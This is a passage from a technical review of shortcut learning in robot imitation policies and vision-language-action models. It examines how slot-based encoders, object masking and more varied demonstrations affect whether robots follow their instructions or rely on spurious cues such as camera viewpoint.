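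The study changed only nuisances, which are things that had no connection with the demonstrator's choice of action. A policy can cope with a nuisance change and still depend on a shortcut. Suppose a robot learns to fetch a cup or a bowl on request, and in every demonstration the cup stands on a blue mat and the bowl on a red one. Replacing both mats with green ones would be a nuisance change. A harder test would be a crossed test, which pairs the cue from one task with the target of the other. Here the cup would stand on the red mat and the bowl on the blue one, so a robot that follows the mats would go to the wrong object. Burns and colleagues showed that some encoders' features represent objects more consistently than others, but their tests could not show whether the policies would ignore a cue that had predicted the demonstrator's action.

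### Slots in changed scenes

If an encoder that happens to pick out objects is more robust, one designed to do so might be even more robust. Chapin's group tested this idea in *Object-Centric Representations Improve Policy Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (Chapin, Dellandrea and colleagues, 2025) and again in the 2026 paper. The two papers share most of their MetaWorld numbers, so they are better read as one line of work than as a result and its replication.

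In the 2026 study, the researchers froze every encoder and trained the same kind of policy on top, a transformer that accepts one global vector, a grid of patches or a set of slots. Their slot encoder adds slot attention to DINOv2 and produces ten slots. They trained one version on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and another on robot videos. They compared both with DINOv2 itself, ResNet-50, Theia (which distils several vision models into one), and VC-1 and R3M (which learned partly or wholly from first-person video).

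When the test scenes resembled the training scenes, slots performed well but not exceptionally. In MetaWorld, every encoder in the main comparison except VC-1 led to success rates above 60%. LIBERO, a benchmark with more cluttered kitchens, offices and living rooms, was harder for the global encoders, and slots did as well as dense features or better. The researchers did not change the scenes in LIBERO, so those results don't measure robustness. In four tasks on a real robot arm, such as putting cans in a bin, the slot encoder trained on robot video succeeded 56% of the time, about as often as the plain ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

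The next table gives the success rates after the researchers changed the scene.

| Encoder | Vectors per image | MetaWorld: distractors | MetaWorld: textures | MetaWorld: lighting | Real robot: distractors | Real robot: textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3M (global) | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| VC-1 (global) | 1 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| ResNet-50 (dense) | 49 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
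| DINOv2 (dense) | 196 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Theia (dense) | 196 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Slots, trained on photographs | 10 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Slots, trained on robot video | 10 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

The fairest comparison is between DINOv2 and the slots trained on photographs, because both use the same backbone. In MetaWorld, adding slots raised success by about 20 percentage points when the textures or lighting changed, but lowered it by 18 points when there were distractors. Theia did best by a wide margin in MetaWorld with distractors, although the paper's abstract claims that slots "drastically outperform standard models" under clutter as well as under changes of lighting and texture. Theia averaged 0.47 over all three changes, and the better slot encoder averaged 0.49.

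The case for slots is stronger on the real robot. ResNet-50, which had matched the best slot encoder in familiar scenes, fell to an average success rate of 0.12 in changed ones, while the slot encoder trained on robot video still averaged 0.41. Each of these rates comes from 48 trials, 12 for each of the four tasks. With distractors, the slots trained on robot video succeeded about 18 times, the slots trained on photographs about 13 times, and ResNet-50 about seven times. The gap between 13 and seven could be chance.

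The slot module's training data also affected the results, so structure alone doesn't explain them. In MetaWorld, training the module on robot video instead of photographs raised success with distractors from 0.21 to 0.46 but lowered success with new textures from 0.48 to 0.36.

The 2025 paper gives two more reasons for caution. It reports an average of 0.18 for DINOv2 in the changed MetaWorld scenes, while the 2026 paper reports 0.39, although the results for the other encoders in both papers are the same. The apparent advantage of slots over dense features therefore depends a good deal on which DINOv2 figure one uses. The 2025 paper also used a different real robot, a low-cost arm with five tasks. With distractors, Theia scored 0.32 on that robot, above all four slot encoders (0.18 to 0.28), but 0.06 on the 2026 robot. The advantage of slots was more consistent under new textures, where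 the best slot encoder beat every other encoder on both robots.

Chapin and colleagues also tried a more direct way to find objects, using the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines objects in an image. Policies built on SAM failed to learn the tasks at all. But these policies received only a description of each object's appearance, without its coordinates, and a robot can hardly pick up a can without knowing where it is. The outlines also flickered from frame to frame. The failure is therefore weak evidence about how well segmentation could work with positions included.

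### When slots merge

Distractors cause trouble because the number of slots is fixed. When there are more objects than slots, some objects have to share a slot, and the policy receives one vector that mixes, for example, the cup with a distractor beside it. Chapin and colleagues looked at which parts of the image each slot covered and found features of the distractors in the slots for the gripper or the target, which they call slot merging.

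One obvious remedy is to use more slots. Since all the slots start from the same distribution, the researchers could change their number without retraining the encoder, although they trained a new policy for each setting. In MetaWorld scenes with distractors, success rose from 34% with four slots to 46% with the usual ten and 60% with 20. But in the original scenes, success fell from 76% with ten slots to about 61% with the larger numbers.

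At 20 slots, the distractors made almost no difference, but the policy was worse at the task. Chapin and colleagues suggest that the extra slots split single objects into parts when the scene is simple, and that the policy struggles to find the slots it needs among so many. The slots divided up the image, but the policy still had to learn which ones mattered from the demonstrations alone.

The Chapin papers show that slots can keep the description of a scene steady when its appearance changes. But the distractors, textures and lighting were nuisances, as in the 2023 study, and the papers did not test a cue that had predicted the demonstrator's action.

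### Changing only the encoder

The Chapin comparisons use encoders that differ in design and training data. Li and colleagues, who include Chapin, made a narrower comparison on PickCube, a simulated task in which a robot arm picks up a red cube and carries it to a target position. They trained on 1,000 demonstrations by a motion planner, a program with full knowledge of the scene. They changed the encoder and kept the policy, the image resolution and the other inputs the same.

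| Encoder | Vectors from two cameras | Success |
|---|---|---|
| DINO, global | 2 | 32.6% |
| DINO, 4-by-4 patches | 32 | 31.7% |
| DINO with slot attention | 14 | 55.0% |

The coarse grid of patches did no better than the global feature despite having 16 times as many vectors, while slots did much better with fewer vectors than the grid. A full grid of 392 patches succeeded only 1.0% of the time, but it was so large that Li and colleagues had to remove the policy's past frames and predict one step at a time instead of ten. They rightly decline to attribute the low success rate to the number of patches.

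They think shortcuts explain the gap between slots and global features. On their account, a global feature retains cues that happen to occur together in training, such as textures and goal positions, and these cues become unreliable when the objects are somewhere new. Each slot can encode only part of the image, so the policy has less access to these scene-wide correlations.

The experiment doesn't test this account directly. The simulator placed the cube and the target at random in both training and testing, with different random seeds, so the test positions were new. But the researchers did not make any cue predict the right action in training and then stop predicting it in testing. A simpler explanation is that a slot records a small cube's position more precisely than a global feature, which summarizes the whole image. In support of this, rendering the images at a higher resolution raised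 the slot policy's success rate by another ten points, from 58.7% to 68.7%. Li and colleagues say they did not measure what the global feature attended to, so either explanation could be right.

The policies in the table also received the target's position in the image, which the researchers computed from the simulator's records. Without this information, the slot policy's success rate fell from 55.0% to 31.0%, about the same as that of a global-feature policy that had it. Knowing where the cube should go therefore helped about as much as having slots. Better information about the target greatly reduced the number of trials in which the arm came within 10 cm of the target but failed to finish, though not the number in which the robot never grasped the cube.

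On a related task, stacking one cube on another, the slot policy succeeded only 5.3% of the time, and in 72% of trials it never grasped the cube. Li and colleagues attribute this to the arm blocking the camera's view as it approached. Their encoder computes the slots afresh for each image, so no slot describes the cube once it is hidden. The demonstrator knew where the cube was throughout. A policy cannot act on a cause of the demonstrator's action that is missing from its features, even if it ignores every irrelevant cue.

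### Removing objects during training

A better test of whether objects help against shortcuts uses a cue that does predict the action. In *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2021) used 27 Atari games with the demonstrator's previous action printed on the screen, a set-up that de Haan and colleagues had introduced. They also noticed a shortcut that nobody had planted, the score in Pong. A clone trained on ordinary images played poorly, even when the researchers hid the score. A clone trained with the score hidden played well whether or not the score was visible, so it must have learned from the ball and paddles.

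Their method, OREO, begins with a network called a VQ-VAE, which compresses each image into a grid and replaces the vector in each cell with the nearest of 512 learned vectors, or codes. Cells that show similar things, such as the paddles, tend to receive the same code or similar ones, so the codes serve as rough labels for objects. While training the policy, OREO flips a coin for each code and blanks out every cell that has a losing code. If $f(s_t)$ is the grid of features and $M_t$ is a mask with 0 for the blanked cells and 1 for the others, the policy minimises

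$$-\log \pi\big(a_t \mid f(s_t)\odot M_t\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two cell by cell. Ordinary dropout blanks single features at random, and the policy can often still recognise an object from what remains of it. OREO removes the whole object.

The table shows scores on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player's score is 100%.

| Method | Mean over 27 games | Median |
|---|---|---|
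| Plain cloning | 73.2% | 44.1% |
| Dropout | 79.0% | 47.4% |
| DropBlock (blanks square regions) | 91.7% | 49.8% |
| OREO | 105.6% | 51.2% |

OREO scored highest of all the methods in 15 games. Its lead is smaller in the median than in the mean, which suggests that a few games account for much of the improvement.

Blanking objects helps when a policy could choose its action from either the ball or the printed number. If each is blanked independently half the time, a policy that uses only the number has no cue half the time, while one that can use either has no cue only a quarter of the time. Training therefore pushes the policy to learn about the ball as well, but not to ignore the number, which is still on the screen during play and can still influence the action. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not identify which objects are causes and only discourages the policy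 from depending on any one of them. If a policy has to reach for a cup that always stands beside a bowl, the method pushes it to use both.

In the same study, a policy trained on frozen VQ-VAE features did worse than plain cloning, which learned its own features from scratch. On eight of the games, the frozen-feature policy had a mean score of 41.3%, compared with 70.8% for plain cloning and 100.1% for OREO, which starts from the VQ-VAE's weights but continues to train them. The researchers think the frozen features lacked fine details that the policy needed. The VQ-VAE had learned only from the demonstrators' own images, so a broader encoder might do better, but grouping an image into object-like parts was not enough by itself.

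OREO's evidence comes closer to a crossed test than the slot studies do, because the printed number helps predict the action in the recordings but shows only the policy's own last action during play. But the game scores don't isolate the policy's reliance on the number, since OREO also improved scores in the unaltered games and raised success in simulated driving, where nothing was printed on the images. A more direct test would change only the number on the screen and count how often the policy's action changed.

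### A cue that never varied

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem in robot arms in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*. They used the Action Chunking Transformer (ACT), a popular imitator that predicts a short sequence of actions at a time. In simulation, one arm had to pick up a red cube and pass it to the other. Six more cubes lay on the table in every demonstration. When the researchers removed these six cubes, ACT's success rate fell from 0.89 to 0.23.

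Chen and colleagues attribute the fall to causal confusion, but the six cubes had the same colours and positions in every demonstration, so they couldn't help predict which action the demonstrator would take. Removing them was a nuisance change, though a surprisingly harmful one. The robot also continued to look for the right object, touching the red cube in 87% of trials without the extra cubes, compared with 99% before. Most of the additional failures came later, when it had to lift the cube and hand it over. Perhaps the policy had used the fixed cubes as landmarks, or the bare table produced features it had never encountered.

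Their remedy applies the method of de Haan and colleagues to image features. During training, random binary masks select subsets of the features, and a search afterwards keeps the mask that seems to earn the most reward. The success rate without the extra cubes was 0.82 with this mask and 0.48 with a random one, so about two fifths of the improvement over ACT required no search for the right features, much as in OREO.

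The search uses information that the demonstrations don't contain, because somebody has to define a reward and let the robot try the task. More varied demonstrations worked at least as well. Ordinary ACT trained on scenes with one to six extra cubes, in varying colours and positions, succeeded in 91% of trials with no extra cubes. But with the mask, nobody has to collect such demonstrations.

Chen and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, the rule linking the true causes to the action is well defined even when the features are not independent of one another. Earlier work had suggested that independence was necessary. However, the proof starts from the set of true causes and does not show how to find it from recordings. In their experiments, they used the reward to find it.

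### Why separate objects are only candidates

A perfect set of slots would give the policy each object and its position, such as a cup, a bowl and the mat under them. The demonstrator may have been responding to any of these, and it may be impossible to tell which from the recordings. Slots could even make a shortcut easier to learn. A large blue mat may get its own clean vector, which would make following the mat as simple a rule as following the cup.

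Devin, Abbeel and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Object-Centric Representations for Generalizable Robot Learning*, built a system that treats finding objects and choosing among them as separate steps. A pretrained network proposes boxes that may contain objects, and pretrained image features $f(o^i)$ describe the contents of each box $o^i$. The robot then learns a vector $w$ that determines how much attention each box receives:

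$$p(o^i \mid w) = \frac{\exp\big(w^\top f(o^i)/\lVert f(o^i)\rVert\big)}{\sum_l \exp\big(w^\top f(o^l)/\lVert f(o^l)\rVert\big)}$$

Training adjusts $w$ so that the positions of the chosen boxes predict how the arm moves in the demonstrations. The reasoning is that objects that matter to the task will predict the movement. But an object can also predict the movement without mattering to the task.

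The researchers taught a robot to pour into a brown mug with no other mug in view. When they later put a pink mug beside it, the attention gave more weight to the pink one, and the robot poured into the brown mug only half the time. After six more demonstrations of pouring into the brown mug with the pink one present, the robot chose the brown mug every time. It also ignored a black-and-white mug that had not appeared in those demonstrations. The pretrained features had not changed, so the improvement came from the new demonstrations, which were the first to show which mug the person chose when there was more than one.

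Pouring into the pink mug may not have been a mistake. The original demonstrations fit both "pour into the brown mug" and "pour into a mug", and in another experiment Devin and colleagues counted pouring into mugs of new colours as a success. Pretrained features made the broader rule easy to learn by representing all mugs similarly. Whether that helped depended on whether the person wanted the robot to pour into any mug or only the brown one.

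The mug example also shows that a list of objects can be too coarse. Being brown and being a mug are properties of the same object, so object slots wouldn't separate them. Some causes are relations between objects, such as whether the drawer is open far enough for the screwdriver. A driver's previous action, the cue behind the copycat problem, isn't an object in the image unless someone prints it there.

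Slots do offer a shorter list to experiment on. Chen and colleagues had 153,600 image features, which gave 2 to the power of 153,600 possible masks. Ten slots give only 1,024, few enough to try every one in simulation. But Chapin and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that slots don't reliably attach to particular objects. The third slot may hold the cup in one video and a patch of wall in the next, so masking it would remove different things. To search for causes this way, researchers would first have to match slots to objects across scenes.

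Slots would also make a crossed test easier to interpret. Researchers could train one policy on slots and another on dense features, using the same demonstrations with the blue and red mats, and then swap the mats. They would record which object the arm reaches for as well as whether it completes the task, because a robot that drops the right cup needs better control, while one that lifts the bowl off the blue mat when asked for the cup has learned the wrong reason.

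## Why do policies built on vision-language models ignore instructions?

When a cup and a bowl stand side by side in every demonstration, a robot can't tell from the recordings alone which one the person was reaching for. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) also receive an instruction with each demonstration, such as "pick up the cup", which states the goal. An unclear goal therefore can't explain why a VLA ignores its instructions.

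### How a VLA turns words into movements

A vision-language model represents each patch of an image as a vector, called a token, and processes these tokens together with tokens for the words of a text. Training on pictures paired with text teaches it, for example, which patches show a spoon. Engineers make a vision-language-action model (VLA) by giving this model a way to output actions and training it on demonstrations labelled with instructions.

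OpenVLA represents actions as tokens too, so it outputs a movement the same way it outputs a word. Many newer VLAs add a second network, called an action expert. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) describes this design in π0.5. The backbone combines an image encoder of about 400 million parameters with a language model of 2.6 billion. The action expert has only 300 million parameters and takes the backbone's image and instruction tokens as input.

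The expert learns by flow matching. Training takes a short sequence of demonstrated actions $x_1$ and some random noise $x_0$, and mixes them in a random proportion $t$:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

Given this mixture, $t$ and the backbone's output $o$, the expert predicts the direction from the noise to the actions. Training minimises the average of

$$\lVert v_\theta(x_t, t, o) - (x_1 - x_0)\rVert^2$$

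The robot generates an action by starting from fresh random noise and adjusting it in small steps along the predicted direction. This is still behavioural cloning, and the instruction is one more input that may help predict the demonstrator's actions.

Engineers expect the backbone's knowledge of images and language to carry over to new situations, as Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*. But the action expert usually starts from random weights, so the robot has to learn from the demonstrations to use that knowledge when choosing actions.

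### The spoon and the can

*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo et al., 2025) tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a pool of over a million robot recordings from many separate projects. When told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator, all three consistently picked up a can of Coke instead.

In the training data, the spoon task appeared in a sub-dataset called Bridge, while the can task appeared only in another, RT-1. The researchers think the policies relied on what the scene looked like, but they did not identify which visual cue the policies used.

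They ran a more controlled experiment with a real robot arm and π0, the predecessor of π0.5. They fine-tuned π0 on 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, all filmed by the left camera, and 20 of doing the same with a snack bag, all filmed by the right camera. Both bags were on the table every time. When they later used one camera but gave the instruction that had been paired with the other, π0 moved the bag that had been paired with the camera in use.

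This is a fairly clean crossed test, because the robot had practised both movements and could see both bags. The demonstrator had chosen a bag because of the task, not the camera. π0 had learned from a correlate of that choice, despite starting from a pretrained vision-language model and a great deal of robot data.

### When the scene gives away the task

Xu and colleagues use information theory to show why training does so little to prevent this. Let $v$ be the image, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the action, and let $H$ be entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. The information that the instruction adds about the action, once the policy has seen the image, is

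$$I(a;\ell \mid v) = H(a\mid v) - H(a\mid v,\ell)$$

Mutual information is symmetric, so this is also the information that the action adds about the instruction:

$$I(a;\ell \mid v) = H(\ell\mid v) - H(\ell\mid v,a)$$

The last term can't be negative, which gives the bound

$$I(a;\ell \mid v) \le H(\ell\mid v)$$

If a policy is trained by maximising log-likelihood, the lowest loss it can reach is $H(a\mid v)$ without the instruction and $H(a\mid v,\ell)$ with it. Leaving out the instruction therefore raises this minimum loss by at most $H(\ell\mid v)$, the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the image is known.

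With the two bags, the camera view reveals the task completely, so $H(\ell\mid v)=0$ and the instruction can't lower the training loss. If a kitchen scene comes with "open the drawer" in 99 of 100 recordings and "close the drawer" in the other, the instruction can lower the average log loss by at most 0.08 bits. Flow matching uses squared error, so the bound in bits doesn't carry over exactly. But when the image determines the instruction, the best policy without instructions does as well as the best policy with them under either loss.

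The instruction may add little information even when several tasks begin from the same scene. Xu and colleagues point out that each recording has many frames but only one instruction, and that recordings with different instructions rarely contain similar frames. Suppose two equally common tasks look the same for the first tenth of each recording, after which the arm is visibly heading for one of two objects. The instruction adds at most one bit of information in each early frame and none in later frames, so it adds at most 0.1 bits per frame on average. The copycat driver has a similar problem, because the frames that matter most are rare.

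The bound shows that ignoring the instruction need not raise the training loss much, but not that a network will learn to ignore it. *APT* (2026) argues that a policy without language is simpler, so training that starts from a randomly initialized action expert will tend towards it. That is plausible, but a good backbone might make a policy that uses the instruction just as easy to learn.

*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a policy performed on two simulated benchmarks, LIBERO and RoboCasa, when it was given no instructions in either training or testing.

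| Test | Success without instructions | Success with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| LIBERO Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| LIBERO Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |
| RoboCasa (24 tasks) | 44.6% | 47.8% |

In the first three LIBERO suites, each scene has only one task. In LIBERO Goal, several tasks share a scene, and the policy without instructions nearly always failed. A high score on the first three suites is therefore no evidence that a VLA understands instructions.

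Lian and colleagues conclude that ordinary VLAs often degenerate into policies that use only vision. The table doesn't establish this, since a policy that could succeed without instructions might still use them. The policy evidently learned to use the instruction on LIBERO Goal, where it needed to.

They also trained on Bridge and another large collection of real recordings. The action loss was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. They call these losses comparable, although the first is over 60% higher. In a simulator that looked different from the recordings, the policy without instructions had a success rate near zero. An ordinary model of the same type reached 55.2%, so it can't have been ignoring its instructions altogether.

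### How separate datasets create a shortcut

Xing and colleagues examined 27 of Open X-Embodiment's sub-datasets and found that only 165 of their 182,158 tasks appeared in more than one sub-dataset. The background of a recording may therefore reveal which sub-dataset it came from, and so narrow down the task.

They model this with two sub-datasets of equal size. Let $u$ be something that matters to the task, such as the instruction, and $z$ something that doesn't, such as the camera viewpoint. Their measure of the link between the two is the normalised mutual information,

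$$\bar I(u,z) = \frac{2\,I(u,z)}{H(u)+H(z)}$$

which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. Assume that the sub-datasets share no instructions and no viewpoints, and that instruction and viewpoint are independent within each one. Either of them then reveals the sub-dataset and nothing more about the other, so $I(u,z)$ is exactly one bit. The entropy $H(u)$ is one bit for the choice of sub-dataset plus the average entropy within the two, and the same goes for $H(z)$. If $C$ is the sum of the four entropies within the sub-datasets, then

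$$\bar I(u,z) = \frac{2}{2 + C/2} = \frac{4}{C+4}$$

If each sub-dataset has one instruction and one viewpoint, as with the two bags, $C=0$ and the measure is 1. If each has four equally common instructions and four equally common viewpoints, each of the four entropies is 2 bits, so $C=8$ and the measure falls to 1/3. The viewpoint then narrows the eight possible instructions to four, and the policy has to read the instruction to choose among them.

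But the formula treats all variety alike. If each sub-dataset has a single instruction and 16 viewpoints, $C$ is also 8 and the measure is again 1/3, but every viewpoint identifies the task. Varied viewpoints may make the shortcut harder to learn, but not less accurate. The uncertainty about the instruction given the viewpoint distinguishes the two cases, since it is 2 bits in the first and zero in the second.

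How much the images differ between sub-datasets may matter too. In Open X-Embodiment, they look very different, but the instructions are similar because most are about picking up, placing or opening things. Xing and colleagues show that in a linear model with weights starting at zero, the first training step changes each weight in proportion to the covariance between its input and the action. Doubling the distance between the two groups of viewpoints roughly doubles the first change to the viewpoint's weight, so the model starts out relying more on the viewpoint.

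### Testing this in LIBERO

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas on ten simulated tasks from LIBERO. In every task, the robot had to put a bowl on a red plate, but the bowl's starting place, which the instruction described, differed from task to task. They built two sub-datasets, each with its own bowl positions and range of camera angles, and used 200 demonstrations per task. Then they tested each policy on the bowl positions from one sub-dataset seen from the camera angles of the other.

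The researchers tried three policies. Diffusion Policy takes no instructions, MiniVLA is a small VLA that they trained on these demonstrations alone, and π0 had already trained on large robot datasets. When the camera angles varied little within each sub-dataset, or the two sub-datasets' ranges of angles were far apart, the policies relied entirely on the shortcut and never succeeded in the crossed test. As the researchers widened the ranges or moved them closer together, all three began to succeed, though the robots stopped going to the wrong place before they became good at the task.

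More bowl positions in each sub-dataset, up to five, also helped the two VLAs, but did not stop Diffusion Policy from using the shortcut. The researchers attribute this to its lack of language. But the scene contained only one bowl, so even a policy without language could have seen where to reach. These policies were ignoring the bowl as well as the instruction.

The experiment shows that pretraining didn't make π0 immune to the shortcut, but the researchers chose different camera settings for each model, so it's unclear whether pretraining made π0 less prone to it.

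When Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task its own, MiniVLA's success in the crossed test fell to zero. Each viewpoint now identified a single task, so the policy could learn the tasks without using the instructions.

### A third object and edited images

The same researchers then tried to stop π0 from using the camera shortcut. One method added demonstrations with a third object, filmed by both cameras. Another kept the original demonstrations and used an image-generating model to show each scene from the other camera's position. People watched videos of the crossed tests and scored each trial 1 if the robot clearly followed the shortcut, 0.5 if its behaviour was unclear or mixed, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, even if it failed.

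| Training data for π0 | Average shortcut score | Success in crossed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object | 0 | 75% |
| With generated viewpoints | 0.15 | 55% |

With a third object, each camera view goes with two possible instructions. If the two are equally common, the uncertainty about the instruction, given the view, rises from zero to one bit, and the normalised mutual information falls from 1 to 0.4. The policy then has to use the instruction to fit the demonstrations.

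With the new data, π0 followed the instruction for the original objects too, in combinations it had never seen. The data had not completely ruled out the shortcut, since π0 could have fitted every demonstration by following the instruction when it named the third object and relying on the camera otherwise. Perhaps the pretrained backbone made "go to the named object" a simpler rule than one with an exception. If so, pretraining did help, but only once the policy could not fit the demonstrations without using the instruction. Xing and colleagues didn't run the same test on a policy without pretraining, so we can't be sure it helped.

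They also tried swapping objects between images. π0 had learned to move a banana on a yellow tablecloth, seen from the left, and a watermelon on a bare table, seen from the right. The researchers cut the objects out of the images and pasted each into the other's scenes. On the real robot, the shortcut score fell from 0.8 to about 0.25. It also fell from 1.0 in the simulator, where the original π0 had followed none of the crossed instructions.

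Editing images works because an engineer has already decided that the viewpoint and the tablecloth don't matter and has changed the data accordingly. The policy therefore gets this part of the demonstrator's reasons from the engineer. Xing and colleagues have not tried image editing on all of Open X-Embodiment, where nobody has a full list of what should not matter.

### Apparent understanding of instructions

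*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (April 2026) tested three newer VLAs, π0.5, GR00T-N1.6 and Being-H0.5, for the same kind of fault. It used ten simulated tasks and 60 variations of them. The tasks included only objects, places and movements that the robots knew from training, so that a robot would not fail merely because it couldn't perform the movement.

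In a coffee-making task, a robot had to take one of two objects. The instruction identified the correct object either by position ("top" or "bottom") or by colour ("red" or "blue"), and the test paired instructions with layouts in new ways. In training, for example, the robot had moved down when told "red", but in the test the red object was at the top. The table shows how often each robot grasped the correct object.

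| Model | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |

Guessing would choose the right object 50% of the time. A policy that ignored the instruction would choose each object at the same rate whether told "red" or "blue", so its rates of choosing correctly for the two instructions could add up to at most 100%. Being-H0.5's add up to 140%, so it seems to use the instruction somewhat, but also to strongly prefer whichever object is on top. π0.5's add up to 105%, close to the limit for a policy that ignored the instruction. It often stopped early, and the researchers suggest that this was because the word and the image conflicted.

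GR00T failed differently. It obeyed "top" and "bottom" perfectly but chose the wrong object for "red" and "blue" 95% of the time. The researchers conclude that it did respond to the word "red", but had learned to treat it as a command to move down, whatever color the object there was.

In another task, the robots learned to pack a burger and then fries, or a burger and then a drink. They were then asked to pack fries and then a drink. Success rates were between 40% and 75% on the familiar orders, but on the new order they fell to 5% for π0.5, 15% for GR00T and zero for Being-H0.5. The robots tended to reach for the burger because every demonstration had started with it.

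The robots made a subtler mistake when the task began with one burger on the table instead of two. In the demonstrations, a single burger was left only after the first had been packed, and the fries always came next. So the robots skipped the burger and went for the fries. Like the brake light in the car example, the single burger was an effect of the demonstrator's earlier action, and the robots used it as a cue for the next one.

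The researchers found similar faults after fine-tuning π0.5 on a real arm with 100 demonstrations. The model had learned to pack a lemon and then a mangosteen, and they told it to put all the fruit in a basket. If there was no lemon anywhere, it correctly packed the mangosteen. If the lemon was already in the basket, it often froze, although it again had only the mangosteen left to pack. If there was no mangosteen, it packed the lemon and then grasped at the empty spot where the mangosteen used to be.

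### Following the word to the wrong place

These results suggest that policies fail to follow instructions in more than one way. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, distinguished two of these failures by recording where a robot first closed its gripper. In one test of six VLAs on LIBERO scenes, they left the scene unchanged but asked for a different object. Three of the models, including a version of OpenVLA, went where they had always gone in that scene. The other three, π0, π0.5 and a variant of π0, mostly went where the newly requested object had been in training.

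In the other test, the researchers swapped the positions of the requested object and another object. Five of the models almost always reached for the old position and closed the gripper on whatever was now there. π0.5 usually did the same, but it reached the requested object in its new position in 42 of 200 trials.

Zhang and colleagues then examined how π0.5 processes instructions. When they moved an object, the model's attention from the object's name to the image moved with it, so the model could still locate what the instruction named. They then separately blocked two routes from the instruction to the action, one through the image tokens, which combine the name with the camera image, and one directly from the words. By a stricter count, the unaltered π0.5 had reached the moved object in 29 of the 200 trials. Blocking the route through the image tokens reduced this to zero, while blocking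 the direct route raised it to 64.

π0.5 had the right feature and made some use of it, but a learned link from the word to a place usually overrode it. Blocking the direct route made almost no difference when the objects were in their original places, and 199 of 200 reaches succeeded. Both routes lead to the same place in the demonstrations, so training does little to favor either one.

Wulff and Cangelosi also found that instructions influence the action. They altered instructions in recorded LIBERO tasks and measured how much the actions predicted by π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 changed. Both models' predictions changed a lot when the instruction was missing or when "left" became "right", but much less when the instruction named an object that wasn't in the scene. The study didn't measure whether the models interpreted the instructions correctly, so a model that treats "red" as "move down" could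 also score as sensitive to language.

### Causes, goals and more varied data

The demonstrator responded to both the request and the object's location. A policy that receives the instruction as an input can still fail to respond to either. It may go to the same place whatever people ask for, or it may respond to the request but go to where the requested object used to be.

A robot that reaches for whatever now stands in the soup's old place hasn't learned the goal of getting the soup. Passing a crossed test wouldn't prove that a robot shares the demonstrator's goal, since it might find the named object every time and still not try another method when its usual one stopped working.

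More varied training data may help. Xing and colleagues note that the developers of π0.5 and of Google's Gemini Robotics largely avoided Open X-Embodiment and collected data in which they deliberately varied some factors and held others fixed. Zhang and colleagues found that before fine-tuning on LIBERO, π0.5 could still connect names to moved objects, while π0 had already lost this ability. But the two models differ in more than their data, so the data may not be the reason.

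π0.5 still failed most of the crossed tests, but it had just been fine-tuned on narrow demonstrations. LIBERO keeps objects in familiar places, and the fruit-packing robot saw only two layouts. Fine-tuning of this kind can create a new shortcut however varied the earlier training was. These studies therefore leave open how a VLA would behave if its final demonstrations also paired scenes and instructions independently. Xing and colleagues' third object suggests that even a little such data could make a large difference, at least when there are only two tasks to untangle.

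## Can a better backbone or training method restore the instruction's influence?

Xing and colleagues got π0 to follow instructions by changing its demonstrations. New robot demonstrations are expensive, so several groups have tried to get the same improvement from existing data by changing the vision-language model or the training method.

### One policy, several backbones

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) reused the design in which each of two LIBERO tasks has its own camera viewpoint and the crossed tests swap the viewpoints. It counted a trial as a shortcut if the gripper first closed nearer to the wrong bowl position, and repeated the experiment with small, medium and large differences between the viewpoints.

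Five of their seven policies were versions of SmolVLA, a small VLA with a separate action expert. One was the original, whose backbone is the vision-language model SmolVLM2. In three others, the researchers replaced SmolVLM2 with its predecessor SmolVLM1, with PaliGemma (which π0 also uses) or with Qwen2.5-VL. In the fifth, they kept SmolVLM2 but reset the action expert to random weights, erasing what it had learned from other robot data. The other two policies were π0 and π0.5.

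The policies were trained on the same demonstrations but behaved very differently. The original SmolVLA took no shortcuts, while the PaliGemma version was the most susceptible to them. Of the backbones tested, Qwen2.5-VL has the best average score on general benchmarks, but the policy built on it had a low success rate and often took the shortcut. An engineer therefore can't rely on general benchmark scores to choose a backbone that avoids shortcuts.

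With the largest difference between viewpoints, SmolVLA succeeded in 62% of familiar trials but only 10% of crossed ones. In the other 90% of crossed trials, it neither completed the task nor went for the wrong bowl, so it avoided the shortcut but still didn't follow the instruction.

The action expert's earlier training also mattered. In a second simulator, RoboTwin, the robot had to put a cube on a mat to its left or right, and in training the background colour always matched the side. The original SmolVLA again took no shortcuts, but the version with a random action expert followed the background in every crossed trial. Wulff and Cangelosi argue that a VLA's language grounding comes entirely from the backbone, because the action expert receives the instruction only through the backbone's output. That output does limit what the expert can learn about the instruction, but these two policies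 started from the same backbone, so the difference between them came from the expert's earlier training.

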